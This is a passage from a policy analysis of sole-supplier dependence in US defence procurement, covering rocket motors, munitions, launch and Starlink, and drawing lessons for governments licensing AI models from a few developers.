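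Carril and Duggan measured concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and a number near 0 for a market with many small sellers. If two companies with 10% each merge, the index rises by 0.02. They estimate that such a merger increased the share of spending that agencies awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It also raised the share of spending under cost-plus contracts by about 5 points, from an average of 15%. In a cost-plus contract, the government pays the supplier's costs and a fee, so it bears most of the risk of an overrun.

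The finding on competition is fairly convincing. The government blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 1998, and Carril and Duggan found no similar change in the markets that merger would have affected. They also repeated the analysis with randomly generated mergers, and about 4% of these produced as strong a statistical result for competition as the real ones. The figure for contract type was about 8%, so that finding is less certain.

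Carril and Duggan found no evidence of the increase in weapons costs that one would expect from less competition and more cost-plus contracts. Spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, by about 9% for a merger like the one above, and contracts there needed fewer modifications. In a separate comparison of 194 major weapons programmes, the total cost of those run by merging companies rose by only 1% to 2% relative to the others, too little to distinguish from no change.

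These findings do not rule out higher prices. The contract records do not include quantities, so spending could have fallen because the Department bought less. They do not measure quality either, and a supplier facing little competition might do less testing instead of charging more. In the comparison of weapons programmes, the mergers might also have raised costs at companies that did not merge, which would hide the effect.

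Carril and Duggan think the most likely explanation is the government's power as a buyer. When they wrote, the US government provided about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue, and a company that depends so heavily on one customer has good reason not to overcharge it. If they are right, their reassuring result may not extend to AI. A developer that sells mainly to businesses and the public has less to lose by disappointing a defence ministry and can more easily refuse its terms.

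### Prices when there is only one seller

Auditors can judge a sole supplier's prices more directly by comparing them with its costs. The Department of Defense's Inspector General did this for TransDigm, which makes aircraft spare parts and is the only supplier of many of them. In a 2019 audit of 47 parts bought under 113 contracts, the Inspector General found $16.1m of excess profit, defined as any profit above 15%, on 46 of the parts. A second audit, published in December 2021, found at least $20.8m of excess profit on 105 parts in 150 contracts.

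TransDigm disputed the auditors' method, including the 15% benchmark, but refunded the $16.1m after the first audit. The benchmark is a judgement, and a different one would change the total. The 2019 audit also found that contracting officers had followed the rules when they accepted the prices. Most of the contracts were too small for the law to require certified cost data from TransDigm, so officials often compared a price with what the government had paid before, which might itself have been too high.

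The audits covered one company that had already attracted complaints, so they can't establish the typical mark-up for sole-source parts. They do show that the government's size does not always protect it from high mark-ups. The government watches a fighter programme closely, and the contractor hopes to win the next one. A cheap part that keeps an aircraft flying gets much less attention, and the buyer may not know what it costs to make. A ministry that licenses a commercial AI model is probably more like the buyer of spare parts, since it is unlikely to know what the model costs to train and run.

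### Did a second missile supplier save money?

In theory, second sourcing can either save or lose money, and studies of missiles have found both. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined prices in four missile programmes that had used two suppliers and found that the government lost money on all four. Changes in production rates explained much of the difference between the suppliers' prices. Splitting an order reduces each factory's output, which may raise its cost per missile.

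Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, reached the opposite conclusion using data on a set of tactical missiles over time. He found that the government used dual sourcing more often after the original supplier had quality problems, and where suppliers would find it hard to keep prices high by tacit agreement. The missiles with two suppliers were therefore not a random sample. For example, if the government adds a second supplier mainly to troubled programmes, a simple comparison could make dual sourcing look more expensive than it is. After correcting for this selection, Lyon found that dual sourcing significantly reduced the government's costs.

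Lyon's earlier paper, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (2000), suggests that the savings from competition depend on how complex the missile is. Lyon found no apparent savings for simple missiles. For the average complex missile, two suppliers learned faster but lost some economies of scale, and unit costs were lower by the seventh year. Since the early 1980s, the Department had encouraged competition particularly for simpler technologies, where Lyon found no benefit. He left open whether the savings on complex missiles justified the cost of transferring the technology to a second supplier.

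Lyon's later study deserves more weight than the four-programme one because it deals with how the government chose which missiles to divide between suppliers, but it does not settle the matter for AI. Seven years is a long time to wait for savings on a model that may be replaced by a better one within months. A second AI vendor also usually brings its own model instead of learning to make the first vendor's. This would largely remove the technology transfer that worried Lyon, but not the costs of integration and accreditation.

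### What prices leave out

Most of what a government loses when it cannot leave a supplier would not appear in even a perfect record of prices. If a ministry gives up a use that its AI vendor forbids, its spending and the number of bids stay the same, so a contract database shows a stable, well-priced purchase. The same is true if officials drop a demand because they expect the vendor to refuse, or decide against a penalty because they need the product.

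Kang and Miller group the reasons for changing a contract's price into changes in the work, options and funding, and administrative actions, with no separate category for a dispute over what the government may do with the product. Carril and Duggan excluded classified contracts, which made up only 1.4% of contract spending, because they could not see the details. Excluding them makes little difference to an average across the defence budget, but it removes the part of the market where Claude was hardest to replace.

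A rise in price can be a sign that the government has more choice, because it may be paying to keep a standby supplier. A study of costs would count that money as a loss in every year when nothing went wrong.

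## Case histories from munitions and rocket motors

Some losses that prices do not reflect are visible in munitions, because missiles run out and officials have to explain why the factories cannot make more.

### From six makers of rocket motors to two

A solid rocket motor is a casing packed with rubbery fuel that burns and drives hot gas out through a nozzle. About forty US missile designs use one, and engineers design each motor for a particular missile. Six American companies made them in 1995. By 2017 only Orbital ATK and Aerojet Rocketdyne remained, according to figures from the data company Govini that Breaking Defense published in January 2026.

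The Department's buying contributed to this. According to GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors*, the Department said that it supported competition but that its demand could sustain only two manufacturers. It was starting few new missile programmes, so engineers had little practice designing motors. One manufacturer estimated that the industry had gone from about 5,000 suppliers to 1,000 in 20 years.

The Department may depend on a supplier it does not deal with directly. The motor makers, rather than the Department, buy ammonium perchlorate, which accounts for a nominal part of a missile's cost. When there was still only one approved American source, the DoD Inspector General noted that contracting officers faced a smaller supplier base and a lack of competition.

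In 2018 Northrop Grumman, a missile maker, bought Orbital ATK, one of the two remaining rocket motor makers, for $7.8bn and took on $1.4bn of its debt. Instead of trying to block the purchase, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, reached a settlement that required Northrop to offer its motors to competing missile makers without discrimination.

Problems with this arrangement emerged within about a year. The Air Force wanted Boeing and Northrop to compete to build its new intercontinental missile, a programme estimated to cost $85bn. In July 2019 Boeing announced it would withdraw. Leanne Caret, head of its defence business, complained of Northrop's "inherently unfair cost, resource and integration advantages" in a letter that the Washington Post obtained and HeraldNet reprinted. Aerojet also made motors, but Boeing did not consider it a viable option, according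 to a Boeing source cited by Air Force Times (2019).

Boeing was explaining its own withdrawal, and the Air Force had already given bidders 60 more days and allowed the two companies to bid together. Still, the Air Force was left with only one bidder. Analysts at the Arms Control Association warned that going ahead with one bidder would give the Air Force less leverage to control costs. Northrop later won the development contract without competition. The FTC investigated whether Northrop had broken the 2018 conditions, according to *FTC Investigating Northrop Grumman Amid ICBM Spat with Boeing* (2019).

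### Lockheed's attempt to buy Aerojet

In December 2020 Lockheed Martin, the largest missile supplier to the US military, agreed to buy Aerojet for $4.4bn. In January 2022 the FTC voted 4–0 to sue to block the deal, and described the suit as its first litigated challenge to a defence merger in decades (FTC, 2022).

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Lockheed Martin Corporation*, argued that an independent Aerojet had an incentive to supply as many bidders as possible, since it would then sell motors whoever won. Lockheed, as Aerojet's owner, would usually earn far more by winning a missile contract than by selling motors to the winner.

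In an invented example, a missile contract earns the winner a profit of $500m and the motor supplier $50m, and Lockheed and a rival have equal chances of winning. If Lockheed owns the motor supplier, Aerojet, and supplies both bids fairly, its expected profit is $300m. If it refuses to supply the rival, it earns nothing when the rival wins with another company's motors. But if the refusal raises Lockheed's chance of winning from 50% to just 55%, its expected profit rises to $302.5m.

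The FTC alleged that Lockheed could give a rival a weaker engineering team, a slower schedule or worse contract terms, and that these tactics would be harder to detect than an outright refusal to supply.

Rivals could not easily have moved to Northrop. The FTC called changing propulsion suppliers "prohibitively expensive" for existing programmes, and argued that Northrop could charge more once it was a customer's only option. Aerojet was the only proven American supplier of the thrusters that steer an interceptor into an incoming missile. Every company competing for the next homeland-defence interceptor programme, worth up to $18bn to the winner, relied on Aerojet.

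According to the FTC, Lockheed also wanted Aerojet because it feared what would happen if a competitor bought the company first. The FTC treated this fear as support for its case, since Lockheed would be unlikely to worry about losing access to a supplier it could easily replace.

The companies abandoned the deal before any court tested these allegations. On 15 February 2022, the FTC issued a statement on their decision. The Department had reviewed the acquisition and given the FTC its assessment. The government had no replacement for Aerojet, but it could still use competition law to influence who owned the company.

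L3Harris, which bought Aerojet in 2023, was not among the four main missile contractors the FTC had named, so it had less reason to favour one missile over another. Lockheed has remained a customer. In October 2026 it gave L3Harris a $250m follow-on contract for propulsion units, according to dpa-AFX's *L3Harris Wins $250 Mln Rocket Motor Contract* (2026).

### The government buys a share

The government was already paying for some of the industry's expansion. Under the Defense Production Act, it funded a new plant at Camden, Arkansas, which allows annual production capacity to rise by more than 30%, according to L3Harris (2025).

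In January 2026 the government agreed to invest $1bn in L3Harris's missile propulsion business, which the Department of War described as its first direct-to-supplier partnership of this kind. The investment closed in April. The government receives preferred shares that convert into ordinary shares when the business goes public, along with warrants to buy more (ASDNews, 2026). L3Harris planned the listing for the second half of the year and is keeping 80% of the business (Washington Technology, *DOD completes $1B investment in L3Harris missile solutions unit*, 2026).

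The deal also allows the two sides to pursue multi-year purchase agreements, if Congress authorises and funds them. Such agreements address the weak demand that helped reduce the industry to two makers. The government's investment in shares funds capacity but doesn't give it control or a second source. The investment may also create a conflict of interest, because the government's stake loses value if a new competitor takes business from L3Harris.

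Such competitors now include X-Bow, Ursa Major, Firehawk and Anduril. Many have yet to show that they can move from prototypes to large production lots, according to a study by the think tank CSIS (summarised in ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*). Investors are more optimistic. Ursa Major plans to go public through a merger that values it at $2.3bn (Smith 2026, *Ursa Major to Go Public in $2.3B SPAC Merger*), though it does not expect to complete the deal until early 2027.

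Established makers can also act as second sources for each other's motors. L3Harris supplies the Mk 72 motor for the Navy's SM-3 and SM-6 missiles. RTX, which builds those missiles, has hired Northrop and the Norwegian company Nammo to qualify as alternative suppliers, according to Defense Daily's *Nammo, Northrop Grumman Get RTX Contracts As Alternative Sources*. Both companies already make other motors, but each still has to qualify for the Mk 72.

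### Restarting the Stinger line

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile made by Raytheon, now part of RTX. The Pentagon became dependent on the missile's production line even though it had stopped buying from it. By 2022 the Pentagon had not bought a Stinger for itself in about 18 years, and Raytheon had stopped making them until the Pentagon placed a $340m order for a foreign customer in 2021.

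After Russia invaded in February 2022, the United States sent Ukraine more than 1,400 Stinger missiles in two months, according to Breaking Defense's *Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine* (2022). That April, Raytheon's chief executive, Greg Hayes, told analysts that some components were no longer on the market and that the company would have to redesign electronics in the missile and its seeker, the part that finds the target. Janes reported that Raytheon also had only a "very limited" inventory of material.

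The Army ordered 1,700 Stingers in May 2022, but the Pentagon did not expect delivery until 2026, according to TURDEF. The Pentagon would wait about four years for slightly more missiles than it had given away in two months. Raytheon's president, Wes Kremer, said it would take about 30 months for missiles to start coming off the line.

More money could shorten this wait only to a limited extent. Kremer told Defense One (2023) that the company was bringing back retired employees in their 70s to teach new staff how to build a Stinger, and taking old test equipment out of warehouses. Automating the work would have required redesigning the whole seeker and putting the weapon through another lengthy certification.

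Replacing the Stinger with another missile was no faster. The Army did not announce that it was looking for a replacement until March 2022, according to Popular Science's *Raytheon asks retirees for help making new Stinger anti-air missiles*.

Despite the slow restart, the United States had given Ukraine nearly 2,000 Stingers by mid-2023. But the government lost the ability to refill its own stock quickly, and Raytheon's executives described how long replacement would take. The delay may also have made officials more cautious about further transfers, though this is an inference.

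A second maker might not have helped, since it too would have gone 18 years without a US order. Small regular purchases, or a stockpile of parts about to go out of production, would have addressed the problem more directly.

### One explosives plant, owned by the Army

A government can depend on a single plant even when it owns that plant. Nearly all US warheads and propellants rely on two explosive compounds, RDX and HMX, and the Holston Army Ammunition Plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, is their only domestic producer (Aris, 2026, *US running out of explosives due to Tennessee plant bottleneck*). The government owns the plant, which has operated since the Second World War, and BAE Systems has run it since 1999.

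Ownership gives the Army the residual rights of control that it lacks over a private supplier. BAE cannot sell the plant to a competitor or threaten to move it, and the Army can choose a new operator when the contract ends. But there has been little competition for the job. The Army received one bid for a one-year production contract worth $202.4m, according to GovCon Wire's *BAE Receives $202M Army Explosive Production Contract* (2019). BAE also won the current contract, which runs from January 2024 to the end of 2033 and has a ceiling of $8.82bn. The Army opened that contract to all bidders, according to HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery Contract W519TC24D0001*.

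Part of the explanation may be that the operator has the expertise. The Army buys most of its ammunition from five plants that contractors run for it, and it told GAO that this arrangement limits its role in production to management. A rival bidder would have to learn from scratch much of what BAE's staff know after 25 years.

Changing the operator would not remove the larger risk, because a fire or breakdown at Holston would stop production whoever ran it. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons also depends on the plant, which GAO described in 2025 as the agency's major supplier of certain explosives. The agency considers its explosives supply chain vulnerable to disruption.

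Building an alternative takes years. At the Radford plant in Virginia, another government-owned site, the Army is commissioning a facility to make nitrocellulose, an ingredient of propellants. The Army expected production to begin by late 2026 but to reach full capacity only at the end of 2030, according to Inside Defense's *New Army report details foreign reliance in energetics supply chain*. Because the Army already calls Radford a "single point of failure" for propellant, it is also looking into building a second propellant plant elsewhere.

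### Shortages during the war with Iran

The war that began in late February 2026 tested all these supply lines. According to Aris, the Wall Street Journal was reporting by March that the United States was running short of munitions and that explosives were the limiting factor. If so, more rocket motors would not have produced more finished missiles.

In August an official called stocks of crucial missiles "extremely low", according to ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026). The war had depleted important air-defence weapons, including interceptors for ballistic missiles. In a memo described in Ynet's *Pentagon warns arms makers to accelerate output as U.S. munitions crisis grows* (2026), the deputy secretary of defence gave arms makers three weeks to present plans to increase production dramatically. Scribner's *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really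 is low on munitions* (2026) recounts that President Trump reacted angrily to reports of a shortage.

The official quoted by ABC News was describing the stockpile, while analysts thought the United States could still escalate to full-scale war if it wanted. Low stocks may have made escalation riskier, or left less for a conflict elsewhere, without making it impossible.

The shortage of missile-defence munitions also predated the Iran war. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had warned before the fighting that it would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

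Dependence on a few makers explains only part of this. CSIS's *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense* also lists uneven demand, complex supply chains and poorly aligned incentives between government and industry as causes. Northrop says the industry could produce more if it had longer contracts. The company delivered about 13,000 rocket motors in 2024 and expects to make about 25,000 a year by 2029, according to ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*. Northrop would benefit from longer contracts, but its explanation fits the history of the Stinger, which went 18 years without an order.

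The bottlenecks weakened the Department's bargaining position even if they did not stop any operation. The Department could demand faster production from existing suppliers, but where only one company had a qualified product, it could not credibly threaten to switch to another supplier during the war.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Few companies make either rocket motors or frontier models, and a new supplier of either needs official approval before military users can rely on it. The FTC's worry about partial refusal also applies to AI. A developer could give a government customer slower updates or less experienced engineers, and the customer might struggle to tell this apart from ordinary technical trouble. The developer would have the strongest incentive to do this if it competed with the integrator that used its model.

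Munitions are no longer comparable to AI models once the supplier has delivered them. A Stinger in a depot works without Raytheon's consent, and Ukraine could fire missiles that the US military had bought at least 18 years earlier. A stockpile gives a government time to find another supplier or to disagree with its current one. A ministry that uses a model under licence has no such reserve if the licence ends, unless it has secured the right to keep running the model.

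Replacing a model should be much faster in other respects. Firing a missile uses it up, whereas a model can answer any number of requests if there is enough computing power. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a rival developer needs neither 30 months to set up a production line nor a supply of RDX for each copy. Once officials approve a replacement and contractors connect it, it can reach every user on the network within days. Most of the delay comes earlier, in testing, accreditation and integration, much of which a government can complete before it needs to switch.

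## Case histories from rocket launch and satellite communications

Governments can stockpile rocket engines, as they do missiles, but they cannot stockpile a satellite service, because a terminal on a battlefield is useless as soon as the operator cuts off service.

### A Russian engine for American military satellites

The RD-180 is a Russian engine that powers the first stage of the Atlas V, for years one of the main rockets used to launch US military and intelligence satellites. The United States adopted it partly for foreign policy reasons. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the CIA and others feared that hostile countries would acquire Russian missile expertise. One response was a partnership to obtain some of Russia's engine technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch at a Crossroads* (2016). The engine was also cheap for what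 it could do.

Under the original plan, a Florida company called RD Amross would have co-produced the engine under licence. The Air Force later settled for buying engines from Russia and stockpiling about two years' supply. It also had a second rocket, the Delta IV, which protected it against a technical fault in the Atlas V. But from 2006 both rockets came from United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, so the military still depended on ULA.

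The research organisation RAND warned in 2006 that the Russian engine was "a major policy issue that must be addressed in the near term". GAO noted similar concern in 2011, but the Air Force kept its strategy.

After Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, the United States sanctioned several Russians, including Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister who oversaw export licences for the engine. In May Rogozin announced that Russia would stop delivering engines and maintaining those it had already shipped unless it received guarantees that they would launch only civilian payloads. This was a use restriction, though the demand came from the supplier's government rather than the supplier. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Engine Wars*, ULA had 38 Atlas missions planned and 16 engines in stock, enough to keep to the schedule until March 2016.

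Russia did not carry out the threat. Air Force and ULA officials reported no move to end the licence or the purchases. Kastrenakes reports in *Russian rocket ban could delay US space missions for years, report says* that the Pentagon had nevertheless estimated the effects of a cut-off. At best, it would delay nine missions by about two years each and cost $2.5bn. At worst, it would delay more than 30 missions by an average of three and a half years and cost $5bn.

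The dependence also complicated the sanctions, which penalised the official in charge of engine exports while ULA, the main US launch company, kept buying the engines. SpaceX, which was trying to enter the military launch market, sued the Air Force for placing a large order with ULA without competition. A federal court issued an injunction over the engine imports, then lifted it after the State, Treasury and Commerce departments determined that paying the Russian manufacturer did not violate the sanctions.

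### A deadline that Congress had to move

Congress banned future use of the RD-180 in the 2015 defence authorisation act but exempted five engines already on order, Fortune (2015) reported. The ban would have limited ULA to five launches. With more engines, it could have competed for 18 of the 34 launches planned between 2015 and 2022, according to an earlier Fortune article (2015). The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence both wanted the law changed.

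Congress raised the exemption to nine engines the following year. A later spending law effectively suspended that limit until the end of the fiscal year. In April 2016 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, told Fortune (2016) that the Pentagon would need up to 18 more engines. Congress had wanted military use to end after 2019, but by 2021 the legal deadline had moved to 2022.

Five industry leaders told Congress that their replacements for the RD-180 engine would be ready by 2019. General John Hyten, who ran Air Force Space Command, replied that any of these engines would also require a new rocket or major changes to the Atlas V, followed by years of certification (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF: RD-180 Replacement Requires New Launch Vehicle*). William LaPlante, the Air Force's outgoing head of acquisition, said that in the next three to four years Congress could not have two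 launch vehicles, competition and freedom from the RD-180 all at once (Defense Daily's *Congress Needs To Make Tough Space Launch Choices, LaPlante Says*).

Critics thought the Air Force was making the problem worse by moving slowly. The transcript of a 2016 Senate hearing, published by GPO, records the complaint that a new engine would apparently take longer to develop than the entire Saturn V moon rocket had. The Air Force had only just awarded a contract for a prototype, two years after Russia took Crimea. The 2019 deadline was unrealistic, but without a deadline the Air Force might have kept putting off the change, as it had since RAND's warning.

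Congress appropriated $453m for the replacement in fiscal years 2015 and 2016, and the Air Force budgeted another $1.2bn for 2017 to 2021, according to Defense Daily. The total, about $1.65bn in planned public spending excluding private investment, is less than the Pentagon's lowest estimate of the cost of a sudden cut-off. Most of that cost would have come from delay, so it made sense to keep buying Russian engines while building the replacement.

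ULA planned to have its new rocket, Vulcan, in service by 2020. In June 2021, GAO warned that problems with Vulcan's main engine might prevent the Department from meeting the 2022 deadline, SpaceNews (2021) reported. ULA had already arranged for an Atlas V to fly Vulcan's first national security mission if necessary, according to Potomac Officers Club. Vulcan was carrying national security payloads by February 2026, almost twelve years after Rogozin's announcement, but a booster malfunctioned on that month's flight.

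The Congressional Research Service had warned in 2016 that no replacement was likely to match the RD-180's record of 68 consecutive successful launches until well after 2030. ULA chose a replacement engine made by Blue Origin, which has since developed its own rocket to compete for the same military launches. ULA ended its dependence on Russian engines by relying on a rival, the kind of arrangement that worried the FTC when Lockheed tried to buy Aerojet.

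### Starlink and the coverage near Crimea

Starlink is SpaceX's network of thousands of low-orbit satellites, which provides internet access through small terminals. Ukraine began to rely on it soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. A cyberattack that Western officials attribute to Russia had disrupted another satellite operator. SpaceX donated the first terminals, and Poland, the United States, Germany and others provided more. By April 2025, Ukraine had received over 50,000. It became dependent on Starlink through emergency donations, without the competition or long negotiation that usually comes before a military purchase.

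The best-known dispute concerns a Ukrainian attempt to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, with naval drones in September 2022. In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered coverage near Crimea to be turned off, and that the drones lost their signal and washed ashore "harmlessly" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Musk denied this. He said the areas in question had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol. According to another article in Fortune (2023), he wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

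Isaacson then corrected his account. In a post quoted by Snopes (2023), he explained that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk refused to enable it when they asked. The Washington Post, which had published an extract from the book, wrote in a correction reproduced by KRDO that Musk had "already disabled" coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast before the attack began.

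The corrections establish that Musk did not cut the connection during the attack, but their wording partly conflicts with his account. The phrase "already disabled" means that coverage once existed, and Musk said it never had.

Reuters later reported a different incident in an article that Daily Asian Age reprinted as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order said that around 30 September 2022 Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser said that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later recaptured the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk had written a few months before the report that "We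 would never do such a thing."

### Withdrawing a service and declining to extend it

If Reuters is right about Kherson, SpaceX withdrew a service that soldiers were using and had planned an operation around, so their drones went dark and their artillery struggled to hit targets. Near Crimea, by Musk's account, SpaceX declined to extend its service to a new area. The Ukrainian navy kept its existing coverage but could not carry out an attack that depended on the extension.

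A supplier that withdraws a service takes advantage of the plans the customer has already built around it, which is the vulnerability behind hold-up, while one that declines to extend a service is turning down new business, as companies often do. A customer can plan around a refusal if it learns of it early enough, but has little chance to prepare for a withdrawal in the middle of an operation.

The practical difference between refusing to extend a service and withdrawing it depends on what the customer believes it has. The Ukrainians thought that satellite coverage reached Crimea, so the refusal disrupted their plans much as a withdrawal would have. They could have learned of the limit from a contract or an accurate coverage map before they launched the drones. Similarly, military users who know which requests an AI vendor will refuse can prepare another tool, rather than discover the restriction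 during an operation, when they may have no alternative.

Ukraine could not set the rules of use in either incident. SpaceX also deliberately limited some uses. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. A former White House staff member told Reuters that some senior US officials shared Musk's fear that Russia might escalate, so his caution was not necessarily contrary to American policy. But a private company was making a decision that a government would normally make for itself or negotiate with an ally.

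### From donated terminals to Starshield

In the autumn of 2022 SpaceX also asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of providing Starlink to Ukraine. The request became public in October, and Musk withdrew it within days. The request resembled hold-up in that Ukraine could not easily have found another network, but SpaceX had been giving away part of an expensive service and had no obvious duty to do so indefinitely. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it had a contract to buy Starlink services for Ukraine.

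SpaceX has since built a larger government business around Starshield, a version of its satellites adapted for military tasks such as target tracking and missile warning. SpaceX calls it a "secure, dedicated satellite network" for US government customers, as quoted in Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The company valued its Starshield contracts at more than $6bn, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts* (2026). They include $2.29bn for a military data network and $4.16bn for satellites that track aircraft.

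With a paid contract, the Department can specify where a service must work and what it may be used for, which Ukraine could not do with donated terminals. But it still depends on SpaceX to build the satellites. In August 2026 the Space Force gave data network contracts to five manufacturers, seeking a more diverse, multi-vendor design (Holmes, *Space Force Awards Space Data Network Contracts to Five Satellite Manufacturers*, 2026). A month later it gave SpaceX authority over the design of the network's backbone (SatNews, *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority*, 2026). If the other companies' satellites have to fit that design, SpaceX will have some influence over its competitors.

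### The quarrel between Trump and Musk

Musk left his post in the Trump administration in late May 2025 and began attacking the president's main spending bill. On 5 June, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*, Trump suggested he could cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk then threatened to decommission Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station.

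Dragon was the only American vessel that could do this, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter about the dispute (Warren). Musk soon retracted the threat, but Reuters reported that NASA's lawyers felt they had to consider whether the threat counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, called for "contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut off services to the government.

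Trump's threat led to a review. On 9 June the General Services Administration (GSA) asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" giving the value of each SpaceX contract and whether alternatives existed. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, summarised in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), the review aimed to find waste. Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* reports that Reuters' sources described a similar exercise as preparation for punishing Musk, and that one called it "political ammunition".

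Officials concluded that most of SpaceX's contracts were essential to the Defense Department and NASA (Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025)). A few faced possible further scrutiny, but by late July the government had cancelled none, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX*. The president had wanted to be able to penalise a supplier, but his officials found that doing so would damage the agencies that relied on it.

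Dependence may not have been the only obstacle to canceling the contracts. It was unclear whether the government could legally do so, and the quarrel was cooling. Agencies that liked working with SpaceX also had a reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to replace, as agencies had with their computer suppliers in the 1970s. Still, the government rarely asks its agencies so directly whether they could manage without a supplier.

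SpaceX also stood to lose from the dispute. About a fifth of its $18.7bn revenue in 2025 came from the US government, and it warned investors in its prospectus that a worse relationship with the administration could hurt that business (Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026)). Each side had threatened action that would have harmed both. By May 2026 Musk was travelling to China with Trump in a business delegation.

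### Rockets, satellites and Grok under one owner

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models and had earlier acquired the social network X (O'Brien, 2026). Musk already controlled both companies. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would still be able to decide shareholder votes after the company went public. SpaceX now sells the government launches, communications and a frontier model. It was also among the companies cleared in 2026 for AI work on classified networks.

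Adding Grok reduces the Department's dependence on any one AI developer but increases its dependence on SpaceX. A dispute about one product can spread to another. In June 2025, Musk made a threat about a spacecraft during a quarrel over a spending bill. In a future dispute over what the military may do with Grok, officials would have to consider the risk to their launches, even if SpaceX never mentioned them.

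Governments can also use common ownership to put pressure on a supplier, but only where they could manage without the supplier's other products. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets because X, which was not yet part of SpaceX, had defied orders to suspend accounts. The government eventually seized $3.3m from the two companies.

### Rival launchers in late 2026

The Space Force has tried to avoid relying on SpaceX. In April 2025 it awarded launch contracts worth $13.5bn to SpaceX, ULA and Blue Origin (Albon 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). In July 2026 it allowed two newer companies, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, to compete as well (Novelly 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*).

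But SpaceX's main rivals were having trouble launching. The Space Force stopped using Vulcan for national security missions after the booster problem in February 2026, and by October it had moved six launches to SpaceX (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026). On 15 November, another Vulcan failed about ten minutes into a mission for Amazon's satellite internet service (Novelly, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*, 2026). Blue Origin's New Glenn had exploded on its launch pad in May. The company hoped to fly it again in January 2027, but it still needed more flights before the military could certify it.

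The failure also hurt Starlink's emerging competitor, Amazon Leo, which relies partly on Vulcan to launch its satellites. A government that wants a second satellite network may therefore have to wait until another rocket becomes reliable.

SpaceX plans to phase out the Falcon 9, the rocket that has carried most military payloads, in favour of the much larger Starship. Many military satellites are not designed to fit Starship, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). The Space Force recently tried to order launches for three future missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered a rocket, according to a summary of the same report in InternetUA's *SpaceX може залишити Пентагон без ракет для запуску супутників* (2026).

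This refusal may matter more to the military than any of Musk's threats, and it seems to have had an ordinary commercial motive. SpaceX was still taking other military work, and in July it won $1.6bn for 18 Falcon 9 launches (Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats* (2026)). The largest order, worth $1.16bn, was open to several approved companies but received only one offer, according to federal records cited by Follow the Grift's *Space Force launch order, July 2026 ($1.16 billion)* (2026).

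The Space Force says it uses several providers so that a change to one rocket will not affect national security, and it expects those providers to resume such missions within months. But even before November's failure, the market research firm Quilty Space projected a shortage of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030, Novelly reported. New rockets from established makers have typically first flown two to four years late, and new providers average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years.

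### The years without a crisis

These cases attracted attention because someone made a threat or cut off a service, so they are poor evidence of how often a sole supplier does either. In 2025, the year of the quarrel, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main US national security launch programme. A study of those launches might conclude that dependence on SpaceX was working well, but it would miss any demands that officials never made, as would a study of prices.

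The military's experience before 2014 also complicates the case for a second supplier. In the late 1990s the military had several rockets to choose from, yet the United States suffered five launch failures in less than a year. Three destroyed national security satellites, costing more than $3bn. From 2006 the Air Force bought its main launches only from ULA, whose two rockets had completed more than 90 successful missions in a row by 2016. Closer government supervision after the earlier failures probably explains much of the improvement, but having one supplier did not prevent it.

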